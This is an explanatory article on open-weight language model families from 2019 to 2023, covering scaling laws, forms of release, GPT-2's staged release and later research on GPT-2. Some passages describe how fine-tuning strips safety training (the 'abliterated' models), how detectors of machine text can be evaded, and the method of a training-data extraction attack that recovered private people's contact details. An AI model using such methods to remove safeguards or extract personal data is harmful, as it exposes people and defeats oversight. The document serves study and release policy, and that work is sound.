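# Open-weight language models of 2019 to 2023 as research testbeds, and the debates over releasing them

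## What a model suite is and what it means to release weights

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model, look inside it and alter it. Between 2019 and 2023, several companies and research groups published the weights of families of language models, with sizes from 70 million to 176 billion parameters. Researchers used these families to study how models change with size and training. The developers had to decide each time who should get the weights of a capable model and on what terms.

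### How a language model is made

Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a collection of 20.3 million web documents. The collection contained 16.2 billion words, which the tokeniser split into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

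The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in ten gives 2.3. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats every time. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and lower is better.

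A model's weights start out random. For each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes a family of models that the research collective EleutherAI built for experiments. Each model was trained for 143,000 such steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. A copy of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint.

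Training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To make it answer questions or follow instructions, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller body of text chosen for the purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this safety fine-tuning when the purpose is to make the model safer. Fine-tuning changes the weights by the same kind of procedure as the original training, so anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and can undo the developer's fine-tuning this way.

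### What a family of sizes adds

A model suite is a family of models in a range of sizes that a developer trains by one recipe, so that size is, as nearly as possible, the only thing that varies. Researchers can use a suite to plot memorisation, bias or skill at arithmetic against size. Suppose a researcher finds that a model with 6 billion parameters can reproduce some share of its training text word for word, and wants to know whether a larger model would reproduce more. Another developer's larger model is a poor comparison, because it probably also differs in its data, its tokeniser and the length of its training, and any of these could explain a difference in memorisation.

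The property that people have plotted most is the loss itself, and it turns out to be remarkably regular. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes a general form with a floor, which can be written

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation (the same form works for model size or amount of data), and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the loss above L∞ falls along a straight line, so researchers can use the losses of a few small models to estimate the loss of a large one.

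Kaplan and colleagues fitted their loss curves without a minimum loss and got small exponents, α ≈ 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for optimally allocated computation. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the computation multiplies it by 0.89. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

The cost of a training run follows from a simple count. On the way forward through the model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, another 4. So, as Kaplan and colleagues estimate,

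training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, leaving out the parameters in the lookup tables that turn tokens and positions into numbers. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 302 million outside those tables and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 302 million × 300 billion, or about 5.4 × 10²⁰, operations. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little over six days to train it, and about 236 days to train the largest Pythia model, which has 11.3 billion parameters by the same count. The seven smaller sizes together need almost exactly as much computation as the largest one, so a developer who already plans to train the largest model can train the whole suite with roughly twice the computation.

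*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of whether a trend holds for a model outside the range used to find it. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Their curves implied that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its training budget and had been trained on too little text. They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters on over four times as much data, using about the same computation, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

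Small models can also mislead. Based on small models, Kaplan and colleagues advised that ten times the computation should go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one schedule for the size of the training steps, regardless of the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. The earlier models were also mostly smaller, and the curve bends slightly at larger scales. Because a scaling law is fitted to a particular set of runs, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

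### What a developer can publish

"Releasing a model" can mean publishing any of several things, and each lets outsiders answer a different question.

| Item | What an outsider can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | What did the developers do, and what do they claim? |
| Final weights | How does this exact model behave, what happens inside it, and how does further training change it? |
| Training code | Does the described procedure match what the developers ran, and can others run it again? |
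| Training data | Had the model already seen this passage, or this test question? |
| Data order | At what point in training did it see the passage, and did the timing matter? |
| Checkpoints | When did an ability or a bias appear? |
| Logs | How did the loss fall, and where did training stall or go wrong? |

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides a release more finely, into 17 components, and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds the training and testing code, and the top class adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and log files. The framework does not list data order separately, though some experiments require it. Biderman and colleagues published a script that extracts the contents of the batch at each training step.

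With a model's weights alone, researchers can answer many questions that they cannot answer through a paid service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. A company can change the model behind a service. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A service also wraps the model in hidden instructions, filters and other software, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced an answer. And it usually returns only text, but many experiments need probabilities. For example, to test whether a model's language fits the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to stuffing a sweater with leaves and with water to make a pillow. The model's most likely continuation alone is much less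 informative.

A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task, and it is often the right choice for studying how people use a deployed product. Studying how training data affected a model may require more than the weights. Outside researchers who don't know what a model was trained on can't rule out that the data included the test. Even access to the data may not be enough. Researchers had used GPT-J and BLOOM, which were trained on public text, to study how the number of times a fact occurs in the data affects a model's answers. But neither model came with frequent checkpoints, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so these studies could not closely follow how the effect developed during training.

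A fully open model, unlike one that is only open-weight, also comes with the code and either the training data or a full recipe for it. *Instella* (2025), a report on a fully open model family, notes that most open-weight models come without their pre-training datasets, training pipelines and optimisation settings. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria about pre-training. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points and the 14 more open ones 16.07, with no overlap between the groups. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap is built in, because the availability of data and code both defined the groups and earned points. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 stated how much data the model had seen, and none gave access to the training code. Later models in a family are not always better documented. Meta's Llama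 models went from 10 points to 6 and then to 8.

According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), people generally use "open source" both for fully open models and for models that anyone can download while the developer withholds other parts. A developer can also let everyone download the weights but forbid certain uses in the licence. *The Model Openness Framework* does not count a release under such a licence as open, whatever else the developer includes.

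### Forms of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model along a gradient, with examples from 2018 to 2022. At one end, the developer keeps everything in-house, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The next level is hosted access, where the public uses the model through a website, as with ChatGPT. An application programming interface (API), OpenAI's original channel for GPT-3, lets outsiders' own software send queries to the model and may let them fine-tune it, but the model stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can monitor its use. Hosted and API access are both kinds of structured access, in which people use the model without possessing the weights. Downloadable weights come next, followed at the far end by fully open releases, where Solaiman places GPT-J, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Her gradient also has a level for staged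 release, which is a timetable for publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with pauses to look for harm.

A developer can also gate any of these forms, admitting only approved applicants. Gating works reasonably well for a service, because the developer can revoke access later. Solaiman calls it an unreliable technical mechanism for downloads, since an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague. Gating still deters some people, as does a model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

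Nobody can recall published weights, because they are files and a copy works without any connection to the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a downloader can copy, modify or fine-tune the model, host it elsewhere, or pass it on, all out of the developer's sight. The developer can take down the original page, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that no method exists to roll back all the copies or ensure that they all receive a safety update. Altered copies are easy to find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, under the search word "abliterated", the usual label for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

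Researchers also depend on this permanence. Michaelov and colleagues observe that the two versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the work on them. A downloaded model stays the same as long as somebody keeps a copy.

### The model families, 2019 to 2023

The table lists the main families in order of release. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use.

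| Family and developer | Released | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February to November 2019 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Staged, smallest model first; in the end open to all |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | 2021 to 2022 | 125 million to 20 billion | Weights, code and training data public |
| OPT (Meta) | May 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | Smaller models downloadable; the largest for researchers on request |
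| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 560 million to 176 billion | Open to all, under a licence that forbids listed uses |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 7 billion to 65 billion | For researchers case by case, non-commercial |
| Cerebras-GPT (Cerebras) | March 2023 | 111 million to 13 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Apache 2.0, with data, data order and checkpoints |

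## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, the American AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models that it released in stages until November. At the time, AI researchers usually shared their trained models freely, so OpenAI's initial refusal to share the larger GPT-2 models started a public argument over whether a language model could be too risky to release.

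### What OpenAI held back

According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the team trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of decent quality, they collected those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. The largest model had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times the training data.

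The improvement was clearest on long passages. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to predict a word that depends on the whole passage before it. Researchers score the test partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The best earlier system had a perplexity of 99, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 and about 1 to 2 for people.

GPT-2's writing was uneven in quality. OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

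OpenAI published the smallest model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It had four kinds of misuse in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People could already write such material by hand, but OpenAI worried that a language model would make it cheap enough to produce at scale.

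OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could rebuild and publish the model. It expected that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could do this at first and give everyone else more time to discuss what such models might do. Biologists and computer security researchers had long debated when to publish findings that others could misuse, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to have the same debate. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months but set no date for publishing the larger models. It first used the term "staged release" in an update in May.

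### The four stages

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million.

| 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models; part of the training data |
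| August | 774 million | Legal agreement for sharing models; report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detector for GPT-2's text; updated report |

In May, OpenAI thought the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and it believed many groups could already train something as capable. OpenAI was judging marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

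OpenAI also listed the factors it had weighed. It had considered how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each model size, how much work a human still had to do, and how soon others might replicate and publish the model. It had also considered the uses it could observe, experts' guesses about uses it could not, demonstrations such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote product reviews to order, demand for the models for good purposes, and outside advice. OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted, so outsiders could not tell from the list what would have made it wait longer.

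By August, some of the evidence favoured more caution. Readers found GPT-2's news articles nearly as credible as real ones, and automatic detectors were not good enough. But OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. OpenAI took this as a sign that developers could coordinate. It released the 774-million-parameter model and planned to release the largest a few months later, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of that model changed its mind.

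OpenAI published the largest model in November, mainly to help researchers detect its output. People had rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that future developers could learn from a complete example of a staged release.

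### What the research partners found

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models privately with outside researchers, an arrangement it called partnership-based sharing. The partners worked under a non-commercial legal agreement, the text of which OpenAI later published for other organisations to use. By August it had four partners. A group at the University of Oregon was studying bias in the models, and one at the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned GPT-2 on a specialised subject. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies were studying misuse.

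Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people would believe news articles written by GPT-2. To imitate a real disinformation campaign, a human editor generated samples and periodically chose some to show to readers. OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Because the editor could leave out the model's worst failures, the 72% reflects the work of a person using GPT-2, not the model alone.

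A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models on a scale up to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion model. Each model is about twice the size of the one before it, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said this small second increase made it more inclined to release the largest model.

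That inference is weaker than it looks. Someone running a disinformation campaign also cares about how many samples they must discard for each usable one. A larger model might need much less human editing even if its average credibility had levelled off, and in May OpenAI had listed the amount of human work as a factor. Three average scores are also little evidence of where a trend is going.

Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to their own ideologies. Its researchers fine-tuned versions for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism, and found that these models could produce propaganda for each position. Detectors often misclassified the resulting texts, but the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a language model. Showing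 that this misuse was possible does not establish how much extremist groups would gain from it, since they already write their own propaganda.

### Why 95% detection was not enough

In May, OpenAI hoped that research on detection, bias and misuse would give it the confidence to publish the larger models. In August, it estimated that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. By November, it had a detector that caught about 95% of the text generated by the largest model. OpenAI built the detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data.

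The gap between 95% and 99.9% matters because most text online is not synthetic. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives results for a test set that was half real and half synthetic. Suppose that only 1% of the texts on a website are synthetic, and that the detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones (an assumed rate). Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged texts are synthetic.

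In general, if p is the share of texts that are synthetic, d the share of synthetic texts that the detector catches and f the share of real texts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged texts that are synthetic = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With p at 1%, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of text raises the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated to about 91%, and one that is right 99.99% of the time raises it to about 99%. The 95% detector would reach a share of 95% on the evenly mixed test set, but with p at 1%, a website that used it to remove posts would mostly remove posts by real people.

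Someone trying to avoid detection could also lower the detector's accuracy. GPT-2's output depends on the sampling method, the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on which methods had produced the detector's training text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 lowered the accuracy further. Text from larger models was harder to detect, although detectors trained on it were more accurate and more robust. OpenAI concluded that automatic detection would have to be combined with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as who posted a text and when. It published the detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that people could also use it to learn how to evade detection.

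### Two attempts to replicate the largest model

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. Training the original GPT had taken 8 graphics processors a month, and he assumed that GPT-2 needed ten times as much computation. Renting 80 processors for a month would cost around $50,000, and trial and error might double that. A group willing to take ten months could instead buy 8 processors for about $20,000. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to reproduce the model.

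Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent much less of his own money. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he reports working about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spending €600 to €800 on cloud services. Google gave him the expensive part, time on its specialised AI chips, for free through a programme for researchers. Leahy had never worked with these chips or this type of model. In early June he announced that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second size, which he called the largest GPT-2 model then publicly available.

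A week later, Leahy (2019) explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, why he would not release the model. He had learned a lot from an hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers, but the person who then persuaded him was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Shlegeris's argument was more about later models than about GPT-2. Someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. They should be able to delay a release without ridicule or harm to their careers, even if the concern turned out to be mistaken. Otherwise, Leahy feared, developers would compete by taking fewer and fewer precautions.

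His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. With OpenAI's help he measured its perplexity on three standard tests, and *Addendum* (2019) gives the results (lower is better):

| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model was no more dangerous at generating text than the smallest GPT-2. He admitted that he had let training text into the test in his first evaluation, and that his published samples came from a version only halfway through training. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but it left out details such as the training schedule. So OpenAI had probably made replication harder by withholding the training code. Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.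 He also thought someone could save computation by starting from his weights, which was another reason not to publish them.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, got further. In late August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model, they and their colleagues announced a replication of the largest model in *OpenGPT-2* and published its weights. They started from the code for Grover, a similar model by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept nearly all of its training settings. They took the tokeniser from OpenAI's release of the small models. OpenAI had described how it chose its web pages, so they could build a similar dataset, starting from links with more than 3 upvotes on Reddit. They removed near-duplicates and very short documents, and published the dataset too.

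The students therefore did not have to work out most of the training settings that had caused Leahy trouble. OpenAI could withhold its own training code but could not control what other developers published about similar models. Google again provided the computation, which for OpenGPT-2 was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices, matching Howard's estimate. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to the original GPT-2's on most datasets.

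The two students who replicated GPT-2 had two reasons for publishing their model. They had no experience in language modelling, so they reasoned that many others could replicate it too and that keeping their copy private would protect nobody. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for countering text from other language models, so more researchers should have them. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers to clarify details, without success.

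### What other developers did

Several developers at first followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which was already building software for language models, published a conversational demo based on GPT-2 in the spring and decided not to release the large version of the model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, which it said was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

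The Grover team built a fake news generator to study how to detect fake news. They presented it in May and at first withheld the larger versions, but a public website let anyone generate text with the full-size model. The blog post *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* compares this to a back door to the full-size GPT-2. While the post was being written, the team reduced the website's model to 345 million parameters and then restored the full-size one.

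The team later released the model itself. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested a more formal way to make release decisions. Developers would upload a potentially dangerous model to a site for scientific papers, other researchers would study the code of a smaller version, and reviewers would vote on whether to publish the weights. Zellers admitted that the proposal had unsolved problems but did not think the existing alternatives were sustainable.

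In September 2019 Salesforce, a business software company, released the full weights of its CTRL model all at once. CTRL had about 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the model OpenAI was still withholding. Salesforce had first asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, to review the plan. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* briefly mentions the release.

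AI21's comparison with Grover and GPT-2 points to a weakness in this kind of coordination. If each developer releases models as large as those already available, a single developer who releases a larger one raises the limit for everyone. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, and any one of them could have raised the limit by publishing its model.

### Criticism and replies

Language researchers were mostly critical of the February decision. According to Howard, many of them said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to create hype. Howard disagreed with the first complaint. The method was not new, but every layperson he had talked to was stunned by the results. He argued that the hard part in the history of technology has often been showing that a problem can be solved at all.

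The complaint about hype is harder to assess, because withholding a model attracts attention whatever the motive. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He saw the attention as a benefit, because he wanted laws on the use of such models and thought lawmakers would not act without public concern. For the same reason, he preferred a plain refusal to a delay of a fixed number of months. OpenAI said it wanted researchers to discuss when to publish. It later ran studies with partners and published a sharing agreement, so it was doing more than seeking publicity, though publicity may still have been one of its motives.

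A more practical criticism was that withholding the model would hurt the people trying to defend against its misuse. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify it and push back, and that this would work best if many people had them. Organisations that could not spend around $100,000 would be left without access, and people who had never used such a model would struggle to judge what it could do.

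OpenAI tried to meet this need without publishing the weights. In May it released about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of the four model sizes and two sampling methods, and it gave a few partners the models themselves. The samples were enough to train a basic detector. But researchers who had only the samples could not fine-tune the largest model or try new sampling methods on it, the changes that made detectors fail. The critics were largely right on this point, and OpenAI itself gave detection as a reason for the final release.

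Critics also argued that withholding the weights would not stop the most dangerous users. Howard worried mainly about a foreign government trying to influence an election, and a government can easily spend $100,000. Zelikman conceded that governments and large corporations could benefit most from such a model and could also build their own. He expected a public copy within months, but he still saw a danger in astroturfing, the faking of widespread public support. Someone had sent American regulators large numbers of fake comments against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Those comments were recognizable as fakes because they were so similar, but GPT-2 could make each one different.

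The obstacle OpenAI created was therefore mostly cost, and it mattered most to people who would use a free model but not spend tens of thousands of dollars on one. This group may well include spammers, since they earn very little per message. It also includes students, hobbyists and small companies with harmless plans. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, who was sad about the applications and start-ups that people could no longer build on GPT-2, although he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly.

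### What nine months could show

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The report is fairly good evidence against a flood of crude synthetic text from many unskilled people, because somebody would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against careful misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes monitoring of public online forums, where an intelligence service would not discuss its plans. Synthetic text was also hard to recognise. As the detection example shows, even someone who scanned a whole website with OpenAI's detector would have found mostly false alarms.

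The largest model had also hardly been available. The public could download the 355-million model from May, the 774-million model from August, and the Brown students' replica of the full-size model from late August. The nine months were therefore mostly a test of the smaller models, although OpenAI had withheld the largest because it expected more risk from it.

This record also cannot show whether the staged release prevented any harm. There would be little misuse to find whether GPT-2 was dangerous and the delay gave people time to prepare, or it was never very dangerous. Distinguishing the two would require a similar model that a developer had released all at once in February, and no such model existed.

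The staged release gained OpenAI roughly six months before anyone published a comparable copy of the largest model. In that time OpenAI and its partners measured how credible the text was, showed that extremists could adapt the models, and found that detectors fell short of the accuracy OpenAI had said they would probably need. OpenAI published the largest model anyway. The findings informed its decision, but it had not committed in advance to any result that would allow or prevent the final release.

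Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20 by then, and that much larger models were openly available. Jack Clark, a signatory of the February announcement who was by then working at Anthropic, looked back on the decision that year. He compared forecasting the risks of AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still lose money by being wrong about when.

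## Research done on GPT-2

Since November 2019 anyone has been able to download all four GPT-2 models, and researchers still experiment on them. Studies of how language models work internally often use the smallest, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

Its size is one reason. At four bytes per weight, GPT-2 small takes up half a gigabyte, which fits easily on one graphics card. According to Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, desktop cards of the time could run a model with 1.5 billion parameters but not train it, while people put the small model to many uses right away. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, later trained a model of this size at home on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card. GPT-2 small also has few enough parts that researchers can test many of them one at a time.

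Earlier studies of GPT-2 are another reason to choose it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines GPT-2 small's performance on a simple grammatical task, and cites existing research on which parts of the model carry out the task as one reason for choosing it.

### Extracting the training data

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who can only query GPT-2 can recover passages of its training text word for word. GPT-2 had memorised these passages even though its average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. Many researchers had assumed that a model memorises text only if it overfits, meaning that this gap is large. However, a few passages can have extremely low losses without changing the average much.

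GPT-2 suited the experiment for two reasons. OpenAI had collected the training text from public web pages, so any passage the team extracted was already public. OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the team could not accidentally design an attack that relied on knowing its contents.

The team first generated three sets of 200,000 samples from the largest model, each sample 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave the model no prompt and drew each token from the 40 most probable. These samples were repetitive, and several hundred of them copied one streaming site's user guidelines. For the second, they made the model's choices much more random at the start of each sample and reduced the randomness over the first 20 tokens. For the third, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected separately.

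They then ranked the samples by how likely each was to contain memorised text. The obvious measure is perplexity, which is calculated from the loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A memorised passage should have a low perplexity, because the model gives each of its tokens a high probability. But so does a phrase repeated over and over, or a list of the numbers from 1 to 100. The team therefore looked for text on which GPT-2 was more confident than it should have been. One of their measures used zlib, a standard program for compressing files:

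score = log(perplexity) / size of the text after compression

Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, so its score is not especially low. A long string of random characters hardly compresses, so if GPT-2 predicts it well, its score is very low and the string was probably in the training data. Other rankings compared the largest model's perplexity with that of GPT-2 small or GPT-2 medium, or with its own perplexity on the same text in lower case. The last ranking used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch in the text.

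The team ranked each of three sets of samples in six ways, which produced 18 lists. They removed near-duplicates and took 100 candidates from the top 1,000 of each list. They searched the web for each candidate by hand, then sent all 1,800 to OpenAI, which looked for them in the training data. They identified 604 different memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. The best combination was web prompts with the zlib ranking, for which 67 of the 100 candidates were memorised. When the team used perplexity alone to rank the samples generated without a prompt, 9 of the 100 were memorised.

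Confirming that a passage was in the dataset depended on OpenAI, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper, because a web search can show only that the passage exists online.

Most of the passages were ordinary text such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. But 46 included the names of individuals outside the news, and 16 gave private people's contact details. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes a prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg" that led GPT-2 to output a person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. Another passage was a string of 87 random characters that occurred ten times in the training data, all in one document. The team recovered a whole file of 1,450 lines by letting the model continue from a memorised piece of source code.

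Carlini and colleagues found the 604 memorised passages by checking only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples, so the true number is probably much higher. How much memorised text GPT-2 reproduces also depends on the prompt. When it always chose the most probable token, it gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159". Failing to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised it. The larger GPT-2 models memorised more than the small one.

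*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) estimates that the attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. This seems too low, because 0.00001% of a 40-gigabyte dataset is 4 kilobytes, or fewer than seven characters for each of the 604 passages. The paper's more important point is that attacks like this one may already have produced much more training text than anyone could verify.

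### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain, from input to output, how GPT-2 small predicts the indirect object of a sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification and generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

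GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The team also measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong one's. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does something similar, mainly with 26 of its attention heads. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. At each position it gives a weight to every position up to that point, and it copies information mostly from those with the highest weights, which it is said to attend to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12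 heads each. The team sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeated name |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and give a similar signal |
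| S-inhibition heads (4) | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its probability |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Final "to" | Lower the probability of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Final "to" | Take over copying the name when the name mover heads are off |

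The "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name appeared twice and where it first appeared, and the position has the greater effect. It is less clear why the model has heads that work against the right answer. The team guesses that these heads limit the loss when the model is wrong.

To find the groups, the team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then reran the normal sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the copy, but only along the direct route to the part of the model they were studying. If the logit difference fell, that route had carried information the task needed. This led them to the name mover heads, then to the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

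They also tested what individual groups of attention heads do. For example, they calculated which tokens a name mover head would favour if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

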